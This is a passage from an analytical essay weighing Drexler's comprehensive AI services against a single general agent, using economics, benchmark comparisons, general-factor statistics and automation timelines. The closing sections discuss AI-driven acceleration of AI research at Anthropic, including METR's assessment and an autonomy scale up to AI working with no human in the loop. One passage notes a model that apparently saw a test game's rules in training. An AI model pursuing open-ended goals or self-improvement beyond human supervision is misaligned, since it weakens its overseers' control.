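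Hanson's explanation is the choice between making and buying. Firms tend to make things themselves when the work needs close coordination with their central decisions, or when it's hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Without such reasons, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. A retailer's forecasts and stock orders might therefore belong in one system, because each depends constantly on the other, while its translation software could come from any supplier. Hanson's argument allows for some large systems that handle many tasks, but it gives a reason to doubt that nearly all tasks belong in the same one.

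Other forces also make technology firms large, including patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulations, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not on exchanges within a firm. Hanson wanted governments to reduce these pressures if large AI firms were a danger. Because of these pressures, the size of an AI company is poor evidence about the efficient size of an AI system.

Data from older industries suggest that economies of scope in ordinary firms can be real but modest. *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval, 2025) studied more than 400 large American manufacturers from the 1970s, which averaged about ten lines of business each. Two thirds of the firms shared some equipment or management between lines. In a simulation, halving these shared inputs cut revenue by 3.4% on average, and by 4.0% for firms with ten or more lines. In simulated mergers between firms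 that made different products, pooling the shared inputs raised revenue by only 1.5% to 2.4%.

These numbers support Hanson's view, but they don't apply directly to AI. A manager who takes on a second factory has less time for the first, whereas a company can copy a model's weights to as many computers as it can afford and use them for every product at once. Hanson argues that it's a mistake to treat AI as exempt from past patterns in business and software. That is fair, but weights are cheap to copy, which is a specific reason to expect larger economies of scope from AI than from factories.

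Separate services have disadvantages too. Peter McCluskey, a blogger whose review Hanson quotes, considered how Drexler would use AI to cure cancer: people would divide the project into narrower goals and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that this might delay a cure by hours or by months, compared with a single agent. He couldn't think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but found this one "close enough to be unsettling". A company that buys five services also has to connect them, and work out which supplier is at fault when the combination fails. Using one supplier would make that simpler, but a single faulty model could then damage every part of the business at once. The law is also unsettled. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (2025) lists liability and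 agentic AI among the subjects that still need research.

Private data makes a division of labour between firms more likely. A hospital already has records of how it treats patients, while an AI developer that wanted to provide health care would have to acquire them. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected developers to find it hard to replace their business customers entirely. The hospital can fine-tune a general model on its own records without giving up its business. The companies and some of the final products are then separate, but the hospital may be using the same underlying model as a bank.

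Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model the make-or-buy decision mathematically in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. One company develops a foundation model and another, the deployer, adapts it for users. The deployer learns how that particular model behaves, which makes further adaptation cheaper and switching to a rival less attractive. If the two companies merge, the deployer no longer pays a licence fee, but it gives up the chance to switch to a model that would be cheaper to adapt. In the equations, the merger raises profits and benefits consumers when the learning effect is strong, but can lower profits and harm consumers when it is weak. Whether it is more efficient for one company to do both jobs could therefore depend on how much of an engineer's experience with one model carries over to the next.

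### Who supplies the market

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hanson. They thought the market for the most capable foundation models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can supply it more cheaply than several. Training costs a great deal and each extra use costs little, so a second company that trains a similar model mostly duplicates the expense. They expected a few producers of the most capable models and intense competition among less capable ones.

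They used the term "economies of scope" for two different savings. In their summary, it means that one company can produce several foundation models more cheaply than several companies can, and they find only "some" of these economies. In the main text, it means the savings from using one model in many industries, which they call "very large". Only the second kind is relevant to whether one system would automate many tasks more cheaply, because the first would favour big companies even if every product ran on its own model.

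Spending on generative AI was highly concentrated at the end of 2023. According to Korinek and Vipra's 2024 revision, OpenAI received 39% of it and Microsoft 30%, mostly through products built on OpenAI's GPT-4 series, while Google received 7%. Yet by November 2024, 16 labs had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described "fierce competition". They still expected very large economies of scope, and rightly saw these as compatible with competition, because many companies can each produce a model that does many tasks.

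The market has since become more crowded. By the OECD's count, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. The number of companies offering the best quality available at some price grew from 2 to 8 over three years, and a company usually stayed in that group for only a few months. This is evidence against an early monopoly, but weaker evidence about actual use, because a model can be on sale without many buyers and the OECD says market-share data are hard to get. Chips and cloud computing remain much more concentrated than models.

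*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, commonly used several models at once. Demirer and colleagues also found that no model dominated every kind of use. However, most firms in their data concentrated on one model, and the researchers thought the growing use of several looked more like experimentation than a lasting practice. Either pattern is compatible with economies of scope. A firm that splits its work between two general models may be comparing prices or keeping a backup, and a firm that uses one model may be running many separate services on it.

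Buyers don't just choose the cheapest model either. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost about 90% less than closed models of equal measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the newsletter writer whoisnnamdi takes this as a sign that customers care about much more than intelligence. Contracts, familiarity and the trouble of switching may all help explain it, which would support Hanson's emphasis on the costs of organising work. However, OpenRouter's data cover just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025).

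It would be useful to know how many foundation models underlie the agents on sale. If a thousand agents run on three models, their abilities are far less separate than the number of products suggests. Brand names don't show which models a product uses. Xu and colleagues note that Cursor, a coding product, combines models from several developers, while the office software company Notion built its External Agents feature on Anthropic's Claude. They also cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Those derivatives are evidence of widespread specialisation, but also of how much separate products can inherit from one family, and some may have no users. Any count would also depend on which agents were included. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, is an obvious sample, but some of the search prompts used to compile it requested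 specialised agents only if they were more significant than others. A count based on it could therefore make general models look more dominant than they are.

### One model, many bounded jobs

None of this implies a single general agent. The formula for economies of scope includes only outputs and their costs, not what the system does after producing them, so a developer can recover the cost of one expensive model by selling millions of short jobs, each with its own budget.

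Paying by the token gives customers a reason to keep those budgets, since an agent that keeps running after it has finished useful work adds to the bill. The incentive disappears if the extra work earns more than it costs, as it might for an agent that trades shares. Large economies of scope could also shorten the gap that Dai worried about. Once one company has paid for a model that can plan, write and use software, anyone who wants an open-ended agent doesn't have to pay to develop those abilities again.

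Any test of whether specialists stay cheaper than one broad model has to include the cost of connecting and checking the specialists. Drexler's case would be stronger if adding a specialist for a new job stayed cheaper than extending a shared model. Large savings from sending ordinary work to separately trained models would also support it, especially if those models came from different suppliers that a buyer could replace one at a time.

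Training costs could provide strong evidence for Ngo and Shah's view. If teaching a model law made it cheaper to train the same model to a professional standard in chemistry, the two subjects would share more than Drexler expected. The joint system should also stay cheaper under heavy use, because a system that costs less than separate ones for a thousand requests may cost more for a billion.

To assess the open-ended part of the single-agent picture, it is useful to compare two companies that use the same model differently. One gives it a series of jobs with budgets and approvals, and the other gives it a standing goal and lets it choose the jobs. If the second company consistently got more value for its money, after paying for mistakes, others would have a strong reason to copy it. If the difference were small, most businesses could tolerate the delays McCluskey describes.

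## Do AI abilities come together in one model or separately?

A cheap general model is a poor choice if a specialist does the job much better, so the argument about cost depends partly on the argument about ability. If Drexler is right that most knowledge comes in separate blocks, a model that learns one block should lose little by ignoring the rest. Ngo and Shah expect a broad model to benefit on each task from everything else it has learned. In 2026, several research groups tested general models against specialists. Others have compared many models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) to see whether models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at others.

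### General models against specialists

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions from chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions include experimental evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and the model has to work out what the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science specialists averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. One specialist, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%, higher than several general models.

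All four specialists belong to the Intern family, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Han and colleagues tested no others because few science models can handle images. In the typical model, about a third of the mistakes came from reading an image imprecisely, for instance taking the wrong value from a graph. A specialist could therefore know more chemistry than a general model and still score lower because it reads images less accurately. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size and training.

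Nearly half of the questions crossed the boundaries between the three disciplines. The models averaged 32.0% on these and 38.6% on the others. The benchmark includes such questions by design, so their proportion is weak evidence of how often questions in science generally cross disciplines. But separate services for chemistry and biology would have to work together to answer questions that span both, so it would be useful to know whether the general models' lead is larger on cross-disciplinary questions.

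A general model also beat a specialist in astronomy. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems from the American astronomy olympiad, 204 of which needed no images. GPT-5 graded each answer as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1). GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, while AstroSage 70B, an astronomy specialist, averaged 0.33. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the general model closest to AstroSage in size, averaged 0.26. The astronomy training may therefore have added about 0.07, much less than the difference between this older general model and GPT-5.5.

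Even that small advantage depends on which model AstroSage is compared with. A smaller AstroSage with 8 billion parameters scored 0.10, well ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 0.02. But Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model of the same size trained to follow instructions, scored 0.12. GPT-OSS 20B, a general model, tied with AstroSage 70B despite being less than a third its size. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader instead, GPT-OSS 20B led by 0.49 to 0.36. Lama and colleagues point out that nobody had adapted the strongest current general models to astronomy. Their comparison is therefore at least as much between old and new models as between specialists and generalists.

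A better design is to specialise one general model and measure the difference. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FrontierMat* with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. Their benchmark has 330 multiple-choice problems from materials research, most of them about the results of real experiments. They trained the model on about 11 billion tokens, mainly from 2.1 million scientific papers, and then on practice tasks. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model they tested, scored 53.7%, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The specialist uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

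Some of the improvement may be exam technique. Most of the problems have several correct options, and an answer that includes any wrong option scores zero, while an incomplete answer gets half a mark. The specialist picked all the correct options plus at least one wrong one on only 5% of these problems, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra and 35% to 49% for the other four general models. Still, the specialist also improved by 8.6 and 14.0 points on two materials benchmarks from other groups, so it probably learned some materials science. Chen and colleagues kept their benchmark problems out of the training data, but they designed the training to fix a weakness they had found with the benchmark.

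Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of modularity within a model. They gave a model with 0.8 billion parameters separate modules for materials problems at three scales (atoms, grains or fibres, and whole components), along with a part that combined the modules' outputs. This version scored 20.5% on FrontierMat. A version with a single module trained on the same material scored 20.1%, and the model with no added modules scored 18.0%. Splitting the training across modules therefore added only 0.4 points of the 2.5-point gain.

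In neuroscience, a specialist model beat a leading general one. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, extracted about 20,000 facts from one textbook and stored them as a graph, in which each link is a fact such as "the substantia nigra produces dopamine". They trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on questions that needed one or two of these links, then tested it on questions that needed three to five. The specialist averaged 89.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 84.8%. The specialist is similar to the small experts that Belova and colleagues proposed.

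The test favoured the specialist, though. Its questions were new, but they were built from the same graph of linked concepts as the training questions. The specialist had also practised the format, while Gemini had no preparation. Stephen and Jha say that a frontier model would probably improve too if it received the same training. Their result shows that a small model can master a well-defined body of knowledge with very few resources. But the study doesn't test the model on papers that aren't in the textbook, which are also part of a neuroscientist's job.

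### Specialists made from general models

Most of these specialists began as general models. The materials and neuroscience models are Qwen models with extra training, and AstroSage was also made by further training an existing model. Before Stephen and Jha trained it on neuroscience, Qwen3-14B already answered 78.1% of their test questions correctly, and the specialist training added 11.4 points. An untrained network would first have had to learn English, basic biology and how to reason about a question.

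This supports Drexler's critics, who argue that broad training is valuable. But general training evidently left out a lot that was useful for materials research, and a university group and its partners were able to add it to a small model, which fits Drexler's revised view.

A specialist model's advantage may not last. The developer of a frontier model could train it on the same two million papers, and the specialist might then have only a lower price to offer. This would work across many fields only if one network could learn each field without getting worse at the others. Chen and colleagues' results are weak evidence that it could. After the materials training, their model's average on six general benchmarks rose from 79.0% to 79.8%, although its score on one of them fell by 2.3 points.

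But that was only one field, and if each new field lowered scores elsewhere by two points, a developer who added fifty would do better to keep separate copies. A direct test would train one model in fifty fields and compare it with fifty copies that each learned one, using the same total computing power. KALAVAI, the study of small language models described above, made a similar comparison with a handful of subjects and found little difference between the two approaches. That result may not hold for frontier models and professional work.

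### Offering every tool at once

An agent's abilities depend on its tools as well as its weights. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested each model with different ranges of tools, using tasks from existing benchmarks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. In one condition, the agent had only the tools meant for that kind of task. In the other, called General AgentBench, it had the tools for every kind at once and had to work out which ones it needed.

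All ten models did worse on average with the full collection. The relative loss ranged from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9 to 47.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the reasoning test fell from 61.3 to 24.0. Some scores rose, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's on a difficult search benchmark, which went from 16.2 to 23.1. Agents sometimes found that a tool from another domain worked better than web search. For example, one agent looked up an AI model in a catalogue of models and found details that would have been hard to find in search results.

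These results favour giving an agent a narrow role, as Drexler recommends, but they don't favour separate models, because each model had the same weights in both conditions. A company could run one model with a different short list of tools for each job, although something would then have to choose the list. The loss may also be temporary. All ten models date from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost much less than most of the others, so a large collection of tools need not be a serious handicap. Tools are also not harmful in themselves. When Han and colleagues offered eleven models web search and, in most cases, a program for running code, all eleven scored higher than they had without them.

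### One factor behind many scores

Comparisons between particular models can be unrepresentative, so researchers have also looked for patterns in many models' scores across many benchmarks. If models that do well in chemistry also tend to do well in coding, law and mathematics, then one number per model can summarise much of the data.

Principal component analysis finds the single number that best summarizes each model's benchmark scores. The researcher first rescales the scores so that no benchmark counts more just because its scores vary more. The method then computes a weighted total for each model, called the first component, with the weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible. The second component is another weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. Psychologists have long used similar methods on human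 test scores, and call the dominant dimension a general factor.

Researchers usually report the share of the variance, or the total differences between models, that the first component captures. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 1.8/2, or 90%, of the variance. It would explain 50% even if the benchmarks were unrelated, because there are only two of them. A large share is therefore less impressive when there are few tests, and it adds little information beyond the average correlation.

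*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied the method to a public leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, and some models appear more than once with different reasoning settings. The first component captured 79.4% of the variance. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula above predicts a share of about 81%. If the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, the share would be only about 8%, so the general factor is very strong.

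Four of the twelve benchmarks were meant to represent paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Zhu expected these four to form their own factor, but they did not under the rule fixed in advance. Zhu then hid one of the four at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a model with three factors explained 81%, so there was a little structure beyond general ability. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors, though those methods fitted the data less well.

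The general factor is weaker in a more varied collection of tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured about half of the variance. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at using computers and acting as agents, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

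Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), including Drexler's critic Rohin Shah, assumed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that one number is enough to describe a model's capability. They gave each of 179 models a capability score and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty score, then predicted each model's results from the gap between the two. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average. However, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and often worse on one that used images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills.

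Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has already begun to break up. Across 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. On a set of four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 80% for the next six months and 64% after that, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear.

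This is weak evidence for a fall, because the 64% comes from just four models. Many models were also near the top of the older benchmarks by then. When nearly all models score above 90%, small chance differences determine their ranking, and correlations fall even if abilities are as closely linked as before. Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are small. In another of his analyses, which adds the models to the sample one at a time, the first component's share peaks at 95.5% and ends at 93.3%.

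Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks are then negative, which he interprets as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself produces some of this negative correlation. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4, close to Krakauer's −0.24. The individual correlations are more interesting, because competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. This suggests at least two groups of related skills.

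### Why scores might rise together

A general factor can appear without a general ability behind it. Rich cities tend to have better hospitals, roads and orchestras than poor ones, so an analysis of cities would find a strong general factor, even though a better orchestra doesn't improve the hospital. AI models also differ in several kinds of resources, which could produce a general factor in the same way.

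Release date is the most obvious reason why AI skills might correlate across models. Nearly everything about AI improves with time, so a table that mixes old and new models will show correlations between almost any two skills. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind. It cautions that a wide range of release dates tends to raise these correlations. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor.

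Researchers can partly remove this effect by comparing each model with the performance expected for its release date. When Krakauer did so, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In a related analysis, Zhu's main factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks share, although the uncertainty range included no fall. Most of the general factor seems to remain after this adjustment. But the adjustment also removes some real progress in general ability, and it doesn't remove differences between rich and poor companies that release models on the same day.

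Size has a similar effect. A larger network can usually store more of everything, so it may be better at French and at chemistry without either skill helping the other. Zhu cites an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Kearns, whom Zhu also cites, removed the part of each score that a model's scale predicted, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Most companies don't publish the sizes of their newest models, so this adjustment is rarely possible for those models.

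The general factor may also result from developers' decisions. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same table. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. In that world, the general factor reflects how much a company spends on training across the board. The post's writer counts Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

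Zhu included only model configurations with scores on at least eight benchmarks, and Epoch AI's analysis had a similar rule, so a program that only plays Go or only predicts protein shapes would not qualify. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score on its general index despite being very capable in its own field. These analyses therefore describe how general models differ from one another, but they can't show whether specialists could replace general models.

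In the contingent world, Drexler would be right that links between distant subjects are sparse, since work on one would do little for the rest. But the abilities wouldn't necessarily stay in separate services, because developers could still put them all into a single network for convenience in selling and running it. Separate services would have a more basic problem in the deep world, where anyone who wanted a much better chemistry model would have to build a much better general one first.

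### What transfer experiments would add

A developer could test whether abilities come together by training one and measuring the others. They could take two copies of a model, train one on chemistry, and give the other the same amount of extra training on its usual mixture of text, then test both in subjects such as law and ancient Greek. If the chemistry copy did better than the other at Greek, the two subjects would share something that training can improve. If it only did better at chemistry and perhaps physics, that would support Drexler's view that knowledge comes in blocks. The developer could also measure whether the chemistry copy needed fewer examples to learn a new subject, which is closer to what Ngo means by reusing the same faculties.

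Some of the contests described above are partial experiments of this kind. Materials training barely changed the average score of Chen and colleagues' model on general benchmarks, as one would expect if distant subjects have few links. But a fifth of the training text was general, included to keep the model from forgetting other things, and over 80% of the practice tasks weren't specifically about materials. This other training could easily hide any benefit or harm from the materials papers themselves.

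Stephen and Jha found transfer within a subject. In the last stage of training, their model practised only on questions that linked two facts, but it improved by 2.0 percentage points on questions that linked three facts and by 3.2 points on those that linked five. It had apparently learned something about connecting facts, either in general or only about the brain. Testing it on chains of facts from contract law would be a simple way to find out which.

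A large gain on one benchmark sometimes doesn't transfer even to a similar one. ARC-AGI-3, which is meant to measure general reasoning, is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it, up from the previous record of 7.8%. But Kaliaperumal reports that Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Witness, a separate set of puzzles in a similar style. In one game, Opus 5 described the hidden rules before making its first move, which suggests that it had seen something like the game in training.

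Epoch AI suggests a cheaper test: finding a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. If models with high general scores also did best on this benchmark, deliberate work on the skill could not be the reason. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills developers haven't trained for. The companies do know, and only they can afford to run the two-copy experiment on their largest models. Published results of that sort would be much more useful to this debate than more correlations.

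### Routing and Drexler's forecast

The leading general models still have different strengths. Kaliaperumal found that in July and August 2026, developers who compared web page designs without knowing which model had made them preferred those by Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5 led a demanding test of repairs to large software projects, with 80.0% against 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol led on command-line work and on a test of long professional tasks. Kaliaperumal attributes these differences mainly to what each company chose to train for, which is again closer to Epoch AI's contingent world. Han and colleagues also found that no model led in every branch of science.

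A router can exploit these differences by sending each request to the model that handles it best. In the comparison on fourteen benchmarks described earlier, the best single model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and a router choosing between just Sol and Fable 5 got the top score on every benchmark. But this router was given the benchmark each question came from. A real one has to infer the type of task from the request, and mistakes lower the score most where the models differ most. Sending one in five of the software repair tasks to Sol instead of Fable 5 would lower the router's score on that benchmark by about three percentage points.

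However, a router that chose a model for each request might gain more than this comparison suggests, because two models with the same average often fail on different questions. It is hard to predict which one will fail on a given question, and the fourteen averages contain no information about that.

Drexler forecast in 2023 that the best general language systems would combine several models. Read loosely, the forecast was probably right. Some popular products do combine models, and a system that sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one would also count. But such a system could consist entirely of general models from one company, so we would learn little from it about whether abilities come in separate parts. Even a system with many different roles might need only one model, since language models can readily play diverse roles, as Drexler himself stressed in his essay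 *Role Architectures*.

On a stricter reading, the forecast requires models with substantially different abilities and a combined system that clearly outperforms each of them. By that standard, it was not well supported in 2026. One general model came within 2.4% of the best possible choice among six, and the only other model needed was also a general one. General models also ranked highest in the broad science and astronomy tests. Specialist models won in narrower fields, either by small margins or under conditions that favoured them.

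These results modestly favour integration, but they don't refute Drexler. Some systems listed on leaderboards as single models may combine several. The specialists in these contests were also far smaller than their rivals and came from groups with far less money. FrontierMat raised a small model to the level of a frontier one with training that many laboratories could afford. If the same training improved a frontier model as much, and the next general release didn't catch up, a system that called on such specialists would have a real advantage. Drexler's forecast would then be much more plausible, even on the strict reading.

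## Did general reasoning arrive before or after broad automation?

Drexler's model implies that broad automation comes before general reasoning. If each service covers only its own tasks, services can take over most work, including AI research, before any single system can reason about unfamiliar problems. A general agent comes later, if anyone builds one. In the opposite order, developers first build a system that can reason about unfamiliar problems, then use it to automate one occupation after another.

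In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Ngo found it plausible that broad automation would come before general reasoning. Deep learning might keep succeeding at tasks with plenty of training data, such as driving cars or imitating lawyers, without learning to reason in general ways. He thought this could transform society well before AI became dangerous in the way people usually discuss. But the system he had in mind for the later stage had to do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as any human. Solving a new kind of puzzle is a much lower standard, so whether general reasoning came first depends partly on which standard we use.

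### Unfamiliar problems

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure reasoning that doesn't depend on practice. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019, the same year as Drexler's report. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within the organisation's limit on computing costs.

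*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) kept the grids but made the rules harder, for example by combining several in one puzzle. In May 2025, o3 scored 3%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the set of games described earlier, where the player has to discover even what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game at launch, while frontier models scored under 1%.

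By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The perfect score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so only scores on the standard setup allow a fair comparison between companies. On that setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The gap of nearly 30 points between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much the software around a model can affect its score.

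ARC-AGI-3 was a better test of unfamiliar problems in March than in November. By November, developers had had eight months to prepare for this kind of game, and an earlier Claude model seemed to have information about one game's rules before its first move.

Practice on similar puzzles is a less likely explanation for that year's mathematical proofs. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Nobody could have trained a model on the answers. Mathematics is only one field, and Drexler named proving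 theorems as a task for an AI service. However, he pictured specialized systems doing such tasks, and Claude is a general model.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can do freelance projects that clients paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. An agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its result at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

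This is a very large improvement in about a year, but the best model still failed on nearly six in ten projects. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because somebody has already written the brief, set the price and decided what to deliver. An employee often has to notice that a task needs doing.

Businesses use AI less than these scores might suggest. About a quarter of American businesses were using it, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% daily. These numbers overstate automation, because a firm that uses AI to draft a few letters counts as a user. McKinsey's *The state of AI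 in 2026* found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before.

| Date | Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | Doing paid work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview: 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI test | |
| May 2025 | o3: 3% on ARC-AGI-2 | |
| October 2025 | | Best agent: 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index |
| March 2026 | Frontier models: under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 | |
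| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup: 79% for Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra | |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup: 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra | |
| December 2026 | | About a quarter of US businesses use AI |

The percentages in the two columns have no common scale, so the dates are more informative than the scores. By the first ARC-AGI test, reasoning came much earlier. The o3 preview solved most of those puzzles ten months before the best agent could complete one freelance project in forty. By ARC-AGI-3, reasoning had almost no lead, because the scores for games and for freelance work both rose from near zero during roughly the same period. Broad automation had not arrived by December 2026, so it did not come first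 by any version of the test.

The kind of system doing the work may be stronger evidence than the dates. Companies are automating work with general models, so general reasoning and automation tend to improve in the same release. Fable 5.2, for example, did best on freelance projects in Anthropic's comparison and also beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup. If Ngo's mechanism had operated, the best systems for animation and architecture would probably be separate, each trained on its own profession's records, and neither would be good at unfamiliar games.

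### AI research

AI research is the most important case for Drexler because his collection of services extends itself by automating that research. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far this had gone. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers took the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation was on the way, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

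The best evidence since then comes from an eleven-week study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and code, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

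The main public evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, although this number is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled, simply subtracting AI's share of the increase leaves progress about 1.2 times as fast as before.

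This evidence warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR also said that other causes probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but said that publishing the details could have shown other developers how to go faster.

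Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but reached AL5 on none of it.

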